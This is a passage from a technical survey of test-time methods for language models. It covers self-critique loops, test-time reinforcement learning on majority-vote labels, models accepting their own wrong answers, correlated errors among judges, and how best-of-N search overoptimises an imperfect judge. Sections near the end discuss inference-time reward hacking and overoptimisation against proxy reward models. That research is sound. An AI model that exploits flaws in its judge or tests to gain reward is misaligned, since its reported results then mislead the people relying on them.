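Huang and colleagues also found two reasons a revision loop can seem to work when it doesn't. One is that the loop uses more computation than the baseline it is compared with. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each GSM8K problem for two rounds, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.0%, but a plain vote among nine answers, the same number the debate used, reached 88.2%. The other is a poor initial prompt. On a constrained writing task, a published revision method raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. Putting the full requirements in the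 first prompt gave 81.8% with no revision, and the same method then lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Self-critique against a sound checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's critiques of its own answers with checks by programs that need no answer key, for up to 15 rounds. The tasks were the Game of 24, graph colouring (colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour), and planning in Blocksworld and a version of it with disguised wording.

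They ran the loop in three main versions:

- GPT-4 judged each solution and wrote the criticism, and the loop stopped when it accepted one.
- A program judged each solution, with feedback that ranged from a full account of the errors to "wrong".
- A program judged each solution, but GPT-4 got the original prompt again each time, with no feedback and no record of earlier attempts.

Self-critique lowered accuracy on almost all of the tasks, and more rounds lowered it further. An important cause was that GPT-4 often rejected its own correct solutions, which sent them back for revision. A loop can also fail because the judge accepts too many wrong answers, as LatentSeek's judge seemed to do.

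With the checking programs, accuracy rose substantially on every task. The amount of detail in the feedback often made no difference, and asking the same question again kept most of the gain, so most of the benefit came from knowing when to stop. A loop with detailed criticism can therefore improve results mostly by giving the model more attempts, rather than by helping it learn from its mistakes. Asking the same question again is a useful control for any paper that credits an improvement to feedback.

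These experiments used models from 2023, and newer models can be much better judges. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a right-or-wrong verdict helped DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, far less than it helped GPT-4o. On Blocksworld, Sunkaraneni and colleagues' committee of model judges did as well as a checking program, though it used many more tokens. Neither experiment repeats the older designs exactly, since one used a single round of feedback and the other used several judges. But they show that self-judgement no longer has to make a model worse. A sound checker still has an advantage, as it did in the older experiments, but in these newer tests it either saves tokens or adds a few points.

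### Training on majority answers at test time

The methods so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) updates them, using the test problems themselves but not their answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, take agreement among the samples as the reward:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a test problem.
2. The program takes the most common final answer as the label, whether or not it is correct.
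3. It selects 32 of the answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. It updates the weights to make the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so.
5. The process repeats over the whole benchmark, 10 times for MATH-500 and 80 times for the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The labels can change as the model changes.

The reward is an exact match with an answer key that the model has written itself. After training, Zuo and colleagues tested the model on the same problems, averaging over 16 attempts at each:

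| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

(AMC is another US school mathematics competition.) After training on one benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on other mathematics benchmarks, so it hadn't just memorised answers.

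Some of the largest gains from training on majority labels probably come from the model learning to finish its solutions or present its answers properly, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems, solving 25.9%, than on those of middle difficulty, where it solved 36.3%. It wrote 2,339 tokens on average on the easiest problems, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it wrote 624 tokens on average on the easiest problems and solved 71.2% of them.

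### Majority labels compared with true labels

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers as labels, then tested it on the same problems. Because this run uses the test answers, it serves only as an upper bound. Accuracy with majority labels stayed close to that bound throughout training. This is less surprising if much of the gain came from finishing and formatting answers, since both kinds of label reward that.

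Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a stricter comparison in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six other benchmarks, so training on the true labels couldn't reveal the test answers.

| Model | Before training | Majority labels | True labels | Share of the true-label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 26.7% | 70% |
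| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 41.1% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 44.6% | 58% |

Majority labels gave well over half of the gain from true labels, but the share was smaller for larger models. Wang and colleagues aimed to maximise peak accuracy during a run. If the table reports peak accuracy, it overstates the benefit of majority labels, because accuracy fell sharply later in training.

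### Why wrong labels can still help

On AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start of training, yet Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. A wrong answer should receive a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the majority answer, which serves as the label. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors on AIME were widely scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of the samples, so most wrong answers received the correct reward even when the label was also wrong.

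Training can move the model in the wrong direction even when most rewards are correct. Suppose that, out of 32 answers to one problem, five give the same wrong answer, two are correct, and 25 are wrong in different ways. The label is the most common answer, which here is wrong. The 25 scattered errors correctly get 0, so 78% of the rewards are right. But the other seven rewards matter most, and they are all wrong because the five matching errors are rewarded and the two correct answers get 0.

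The size of the update depends on how each reward compares with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Here the five matching answers have an advantage of +2.3, and all the rest have −0.4. The two correct answers are therefore penalized as much as nonsensical ones. The model can improve on this problem only through training on other problems.

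The AIME result fits this account. Before training, a vote was right for 37% of the problems. Afterwards, a single attempt was right 40.2% of the time, a difference of about one problem out of 30. TTRL mostly made one attempt as accurate as the earlier vote. It achieved more on AMC, where the accuracy of single attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above that of the model's original vote among 16 answers. The model could not have improved that much by learning only the first set of labels.

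### Collapse when the majority is wrong

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), argues that all rewards a model derives from itself work in basically the same way, by strengthening answers the model already prefers. This helps when the preferred answer is usually correct. In the paper's experiments, every method that used such rewards eventually collapsed, and changing the training settings didn't prevent it.

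Training a model to strengthen its most common answer can raise accuracy while reducing coverage, the chance that at least one of several samples is correct. In an invented example with two problems, the model gives the correct answer to the first 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. These figures are reversed for the second, so a single attempt is right 35% of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its leading answer, average accuracy rises to 50%. But eight samples of the second problem, which used to include a correct answer 94% of the time, now never do, so a better selector can no longer help on that problem.

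The damage can also spread between problems, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. When Wang and colleagues trained their three Qwen3 models with majority labels, accuracy rose at first and then dropped rapidly. The labels had been getting less accurate before the drop, which suggests that wrong labels make the model worse and the worse model then produces more wrong labels.

Training became stable when it was repeated without the problems whose majority answer was wrong. This is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the instability, and the same pattern appeared with logic puzzles and with a model from another family, Phi-4-mini. Excluding these problems isn't a remedy in itself, since identifying the wrong labels requires the true answers.

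Adding true answers at random didn't help either. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with true answers for a random 20% of the problems and majority labels for the rest. It reached 35.5%, slightly below the 36.5% it reached with majority labels alone. Their method, CARE, also uses true answers for 20% of the problems, but selects which ones. One small classifier predicts which majority labels are reliable enough to keep. Another estimates where a true answer would change the update most, and the program requests answers for those problems. It drops the rest. This reached 43.6%, a point below training with every true label. The comparison with random labelling suggests that discarding bad labels matters as much as adding good ones.

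### Methods that try to repair the labels

Other successors to TTRL are designed to work without true answers. Their main difficulty is that agreement is least reliable on hard problems, where a model has most to learn. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies label reliability as critical to successful training. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only under strict conditions, and adds negative labels that rule out answers without identifying a correct one.

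*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares majority labels with labels chosen by self-verification, in which the model checks its own candidates. Self-verification was more accurate by up to about five points when few samples agreed, but made almost no difference when agreement was moderate or high. The method therefore chooses labels by self-verification only when agreement is low, and skips a problem if no candidate passes.

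The method is also designed to preserve coverage. During training with majority labels, the model's answers became more similar in length before coverage fell. On problems with high agreement, the method therefore gives a small bonus to matching answers that are unusually long or short. Across six benchmarks, it beat TTRL by an average of 9.8 points on single attempts and 18.7 points on coverage with 16 samples. However, length is a crude measure of variety, since a model could get the bonus by padding the same solution.

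Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, weight the votes by confidence instead. At each token, their method measures the gap between the two most probable options, and an answer gets more weight if this gap stays steady. The method also reduces the reward when the most confident sample disagrees with the chosen label. If that sample has a confidence of 0.95 and the highest confidence among samples that support the label is 0.82, matching answers get a reward of 0.82 ÷ 0.95, or 0.86, instead of 1. A confident minority can therefore reduce the reward for matching a wrong label, but a mistake the model makes often and confidently still gets the full reward.

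*MS-TTRL* (2026), which deals with problems that have several correct answers, points out that most of these methods still depend on how often an answer occurs. On such problems, ordinary TTRL uses the most common answer as the label and penalises every other correct one, so the reward is wrong even when the most common answer is right.

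## Why a model accepts its own wrong answers

A model is unlikely to catch a mistake that it often makes with confidence. The same weights produce both the answer and the check, so the missing fact or misreading that caused the error is usually still there. In the earlier car example, a model that wrongly averages the two speeds will probably average them again when it checks, and find that the answer matches.

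The judge's errors are correlated with those of the solver, the model that wrote the answer. This can make a judge much less useful than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose a solver answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and two judges each make 20 mistakes assessing the answers. The first judge's mistakes are unrelated to the solver's, so it rejects 14 of the 70 right answers and accepts 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The second judge has the same gaps in knowledge as the solver, and it accepts all the right answers but also 20 of the 30 wrong ones.

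| | Judge with unrelated errors | Judge with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation with the solver's errors | 0 | 0.76 |
| Precision | 90% | 78% |

A second check makes the difference larger. If another judge with unrelated errors must also accept each answer, only about one wrong answer gets through and precision rises to 97%, but 25 right answers are rejected. A second check by the judge with shared errors would only repeat its mistakes.

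### Own errors and other models' errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that six small open-weight models, tested on questions about medical images, were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than each other's. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, with no indication of which model had written them. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

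When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases, so hiding the answer didn't solve the problem. A narrower question worked better. The model first identified the smallest visible difference between its answer and a competing one, then examined the image for that difference without seeing either answer. This method overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

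Medical images are an unusually hard case. The judges accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, and Jin and colleagues found that the rate for five of the models was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones.

The bias towards acceptance also appears with plain text. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without writing out any reasoning and got 75.5% right. It then accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, about 82% of the accepted answers are right, only six points above its accuracy before checking.

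Kumaran and colleagues also gave the model wrong answers from other sources, using 1,929 of the questions:

| Source of the wrong answer | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B itself | 59% |
| GPT-4o, asked for a plausible wrong answer | 31% |
| A clearly wrong answer on the same topic | 11% |
| The answer to an unrelated question | 2% |

The difference between 59% and 31% overstates the effect of authorship. Gemma's own wrong answers were all to questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o's wrong answers included many to questions that Gemma had answered correctly and could therefore judge more easily.

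However, Gemma did more than repeat its answering process when it checked its answers. It rejected about a third of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose to 79.2% when it could revise them. The model always chose its most probable tokens, so random resampling can't explain the improvement. The probabilities it had given to the words of a wrong answer didn't predict whether it would reject that answer, which suggests that Gemma used other information when checking.

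### Preference for its own answers

Judges can also favour their own answers over those of other models, a tendency called self-preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured it on tasks with known answers by having eleven models each compare their own answers with those of seven other models. Among MATH-500 pairs where exactly one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the times it chose its own. However, its own answer was usually the right one in these pairs, so a judge that always chose its own would also have scored well.

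When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it preferred its own answer in 86% of cases on MATH-500 and 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Stronger models were wrong less often, but they tended to prefer their wrong answers at a higher rate than weaker models did. These models judged immediately, and writing out reasoning first reduced the problem. Models trained to reason at length had it least.

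In best-of-N, a model's general preference for its own answers does no harm, because it wrote all the candidates. Errors that the model makes both when answering and when judging are more damaging, because they raise the scores of candidates that contain its usual mistake. Either problem can end an iterative search too early.

Shared errors also affect how models judge other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. They therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider or family. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong sign that frontier judges favoured their own families, but its judges rated responses for child safety, not correctness.

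### Verifier gain across 37 models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared how models judge their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge. The judging model read a problem and an answer described as a student's, reasoned step by step, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

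Their main measure is verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the solver

In the example with 100 questions, verifier gain is 20 points for the judge with unrelated errors and 8 points for the judge with shared errors. Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the model resampled until the judge accepted an answer. Calculating it takes only one round of judging, so it uses much less compute than running the search.

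To test this, Lu and colleagues ran the search with all 144 solver-judge pairings of 12 models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. The solver had up to ten attempts at each problem, and if the judge rejected them all, the last attempt counted. Pairs with a higher verifier gain did improve more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

Verifier gain is therefore useful for comparing judges, but it can overstate the improvement from resampling because it pools precision over a whole benchmark. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard problem, verifier gain would be 25 points, but resampling could add only about 11.

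Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from other model families. Better solvers gained no more from self-judgement than weaker ones did. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Some of this pattern would appear even without bias. Verifier gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, so a strong model has little room to improve when it judges itself. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would add 26 points for a solver with 30% accuracy, but only 6 for one with 90%. The averages for judging other families include many weak solvers, whose mistakes are also easier to spot. Jin and colleagues corrected for how convincing each model's errors are and still found that models favour their own, though only on medical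 images.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were, by converting the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The more similar the solver's and judge's solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. When the two models came from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend. This measure picks up similar wording and methods, which aren't quite the same as shared mistakes.

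The family labels are also rough. The four models in the DeepSeek family were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further on output from its larger R1 model. When one of them judged a Qwen model, the study counted the pair as from different families.

### Checks during the first attempt

In experiments by Lu and colleagues, training a model to reason made its self-judgement less useful. They compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further, including with reinforcement learning. The further-trained versions solved more problems and were better at judging answers from other model families, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging themselves.

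Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. The researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a model's first drafts are wrong on 40 of 100 problems, and its checks catch and repair half of those errors. If it checks only after giving an answer, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. If it checks while solving, its first answers are already 80% accurate, and the remaining 20 errors are the ones its checks miss. Repeating the same checks afterwards adds nothing, even though the model is as good at checking as before.

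The explanation is plausible, but the phrase count doesn't prove it. A model can write "wait" without finding an error, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek differ from the older families in other ways. A stronger test would be to prevent a model from checking its work while it solves a problem, then measure whether a separate check recovers the lost accuracy.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these results, because it found that self-verification becomes more useful as models receive more pretraining. Song and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" for the rise in accuracy when a model discards answers it rates poorly. This is close to verifier gain, whereas elsewhere in this text the term means the shortfall from coverage.

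The relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement, grew with pretraining. If filtering raises the share of right answers to a problem from 40% to 52%, the gain is 12 points out of a possible 60, or 20%. A rise from 90% to 92% is also 20%, although the gain is only two points. Song and colleagues found no such trend in the absolute gap, which Lu and colleagues measured.

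Song and colleagues also tested only base models from older families, so the two sets of results are compatible. More pretraining may help a model catch a larger share of its errors, while reasoning training leads it to catch many of them before answering.

Very small models gained almost nothing from self-verification, even when they could solve some of the problems. Combining different forms of judgement helped larger models, because the errors partly differed from one form to another. Qwen2-72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three forms alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

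### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Self-judgement is most likely to work when checking an answer takes less work or knowledge than finding it. To check a completed Sudoku, a model only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. It can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. But checking a matrix product mostly means doing the multiplication again, and recognising a wrong date usually requires knowing the right one.

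Lu and colleagues' results broadly follow this pattern. Verifier gains were higher for Sudoku, the logic task 3SAT, and the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and AIME than for matrix multiplication and questions that depend on common sense or academic knowledge.

A simple check helps only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues found that self-verification raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the smaller versions, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, gained essentially nothing. They suggest that most models had seen examples of checking mathematics during pretraining, but not of checking Sudoku.

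On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, self-verification raised accuracy by less than one point at every size of Qwen2. The largest version answered only 41% correctly, which left plenty of room for improvement.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can recognise facts they can't recall. They trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge statements about these facts before they could produce the answers themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models also retained their ability to judge statements better than their ability to produce answers. With enough training on a fact, most models could do both.

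Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models they tested had already learned the facts well, but this is hard to reconcile with those models' accuracy of 41% or less. The source of the answers may matter more. Davidson and colleagues supplied a true answer and a false one, while Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had just written. Being able to recognise the right answer doesn't help a model that never produces it, and a model already associates its own wrong answers with the question.

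After training on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A self-check would therefore often miss an outdated answer.

The same paper tested frontier models on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about half the time. It accepted the correct score in 80% of cases and rejected an altered one in 88%. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, its average accuracy at recalling share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers stayed at 45%. It accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%).

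### Judges from other providers

The strongest models also share many errors with each other, so a judge from another provider may accept the same wrong answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs from an existing benchmark. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors.

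Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges, where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge.

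Mistakes in the benchmark could explain part of this correlation, because good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge makes independent errors on another 4% of pairs. The judges would appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels and found it small, but they used ten weaker judges, whose own errors far outnumbered the wrong labels.

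These judges assessed other models' answers, and Davidson and colleagues supplied the statements in their tests, so neither experiment measures how readily a frontier model accepts its own mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano's 78% recovery in software repair shows that a recent model can sometimes choose well among its own answers.

Weaker models' errors were more independent. The correlation between the errors of frontier and small open-weight judges was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than a vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, because the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time.

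## Why more search can lower accuracy

A judge that overrates a few wrong answers can make best-of-N less accurate as N grows. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to a problem are correct. Another 1% are wrong but so persuasive that the judge scores them highest of all. The judge scores the remaining 69%, also wrong, below every correct answer. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the samples include a correct answer and no persuasive error:

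accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.69^N

Here 0.99^N is the chance of drawing no persuasive errors, and 0.69^N is the chance of drawing only ordinary ones.

| Samples | Judge with fine-grained scores | Same judge, accepting or rejecting | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 73.4% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
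| 500 | 0.7% | 96.8% | 100.0% |

Accuracy peaks at ten samples, and from 120 samples on it is lower than with no search. Yet this judge scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one in 69 of 70 cases, or 98.6%, so it would look excellent in an ordinary test.

The third column shows accuracy when the same judge only accepts or rejects answers, and accepts both the correct ones and the persuasive errors. As with any accept-or-reject judge, accuracy levels off at the judge's precision, the fraction of accepted answers that are correct, which is 30/31. Tied scores made selection worse in several experiments with few samples, but they help here because the persuasive errors no longer rank above the correct answers.

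The example assumes independent samples and a judge that always ranks the persuasive errors first. If these errors were ten times rarer, accuracy would peak at 98% with about 16 samples and fall below 30% after about 1,200. The drop can also be hard to see in a benchmark average. If only one problem in ten has persuasive errors, the average peaks at about 98% and then falls slowly towards 90%, while accuracy on those problems falls to zero.

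### Resampling against incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of false positives using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the benchmarks' original unit tests, then graded them with much larger hidden test sets. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also truncated decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

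With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets a program that passes the tests, so accuracy equals the share of passing programs that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models. For many of them it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not match it with any amount of resampling. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

Raising the limit on attempts only adds answers to tasks that would otherwise have none, so it doesn't by itself reduce the number of tasks solved. But it does harm when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, each accepted wrong program a penalty, and each unanswered task 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they analysed, even ignoring the computation used.

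Later attempts are riskier because the easy tasks leave the pool first. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues describe 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These figures imply the following:

| Attempt | Tasks that need this attempt | Accepted programs that are correct |
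|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% |

By the second attempt, 83% of the remaining tasks are hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, an attempt helps only when more than half of the programs accepted at that point are correct, so the system should stop after two attempts. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, the share has to exceed 91%, and even the first attempt does more harm than good.

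The best limit on search length varied a lot between models. False positives rose much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, so longer searches were worthwhile for them when wrong answers carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The models tested are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge that accepts some wrong answers, including a model judging itself.

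### How far best-of-N moves from ordinary answers

Theories of overoptimisation need a measure of how hard a search pushes on a reward. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers the search returns and the model's ordinary answers. It is zero when the two have the same distribution, and it grows as the search favours answers the model rarely writes. For best-of-N, the standard formula is:

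KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The logarithm is natural. To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score below the selected one. For a single random sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its probability density is N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected answers, which is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

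The divergence given by the formula grows slowly, from 1.4 for 10 samples to 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists the formula as an upper bound, and the true value can be far below it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. A model with only two equally likely answers behaves this way, because selection can do no more than always return the better one.

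The same reasoning explains the difference between the two kinds of judge in the first example. If a judge accepts 31% of answers, the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.31), or 1.2, because the judge scores all accepted answers equally. With the fine-grained scores, the search keeps narrowing until it returns only the top 1% of answers, a divergence of 4.6.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall with reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" models. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and measured their quality by the gold score. For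 best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed this curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, and disappears at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples. It falls far more gradually than in the first example, where the judge makes its worst errors every time. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to better answers.

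Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They reach this conclusion because random noise in the scores isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the score is then a gain in true quality, so true quality still rises with the score.

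Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the height of the peak to the amount of data behind the reward. In their model, the greatest possible gain from M comparisons is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and KL)

Once the divergence exceeds log M, the data contain too little information to support further gains. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed √(log M), but for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well.

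Their analysis also shows that selecting for higher scores can't reduce expected quality if each score is the best possible estimate of quality given the evidence. The average score of the selected answers then equals their average true quality, although the gains from more search still level off. Expected quality can fall only if the scores are too high on average for the answers the search selects. A judge can be well calibrated on ordinary answers and still overrate the selected ones, because those answers are rare.

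### Whether there is only one peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that average true quality has at most one turning point as N increases. It could rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem has the following conditions:

- Increasing N makes higher-scoring answers more likely relative to lower-scoring ones, across the whole range of scores.
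- The proportional effect of a small increase in N is larger for answers with higher scores.
- True quality is never negative and has an upper limit.

Best-of-N satisfies the conditions on N for any judge that never gives tied scores, and correctness satisfies the condition on quality. But the conditions aren't sufficient. The first example shows this if one in 10,000 samples is an exceptionally clear correct solution that the judge scores above even the persuasive errors. Accuracy is still 88% with 10 samples and falls to about 5.5% with 500, but it then recovers to 63% with 10,000 and 99% with 50,000, so the curve has two turning points. The published proof fails in such cases because it applies a rule for fixed functions to a function that changes with N.

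The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if we also assume that true quality rises and then falls at most once as the judge's score increases. This is plausible for many judges, but it has to be checked, because the clear, complete solutions that Zhao and colleagues expected larger pools to contain could make quality rise a second time.

### Coverage and regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits on how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who tested self-correction.) Their analysis uses three quantities:

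- **Regret** is the shortfall in true quality compared with a better way of answering, such as always giving a correct answer.
- **The coverage coefficient C** measures how rarely the model produces such answers. If it is right with probability p, and the comparison is with always being right, C is 1/p. This is not coverage in the sense of pass@N, and a high value is bad.
- **The judge's error ε²** is the average squared difference between its score and the true quality, measured on the model's ordinary answers.

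For a problem where answers are simply right or wrong, their bound for best-of-N has this form, leaving out constants:

regret ≤ e^(−N/C) + √(N × ε²)

The exponential term is the risk that no sample is correct, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. The square-root term is the risk of selecting an answer that the judge overrates. In the first example, a judge that scored persuasive errors close to 1 instead of 0, and made no other large errors, would have an ε² of about 0.01. The square-root term would then reach 1, the worst possible regret, at 100 samples. An upper bound doesn't show that accuracy must fall, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss grows at about this rate.

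No selection method can avoid the problem entirely. For any method, there are cases where regret is at least ¼ × √(C × ε²), which is 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 when C = 20 and ε² = 0.01. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible guarantee on right-or-wrong tasks, but even with the best N it can fall well short on tasks with degrees of quality, such as judging a whole proof.

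### Smaller pools and softer selection

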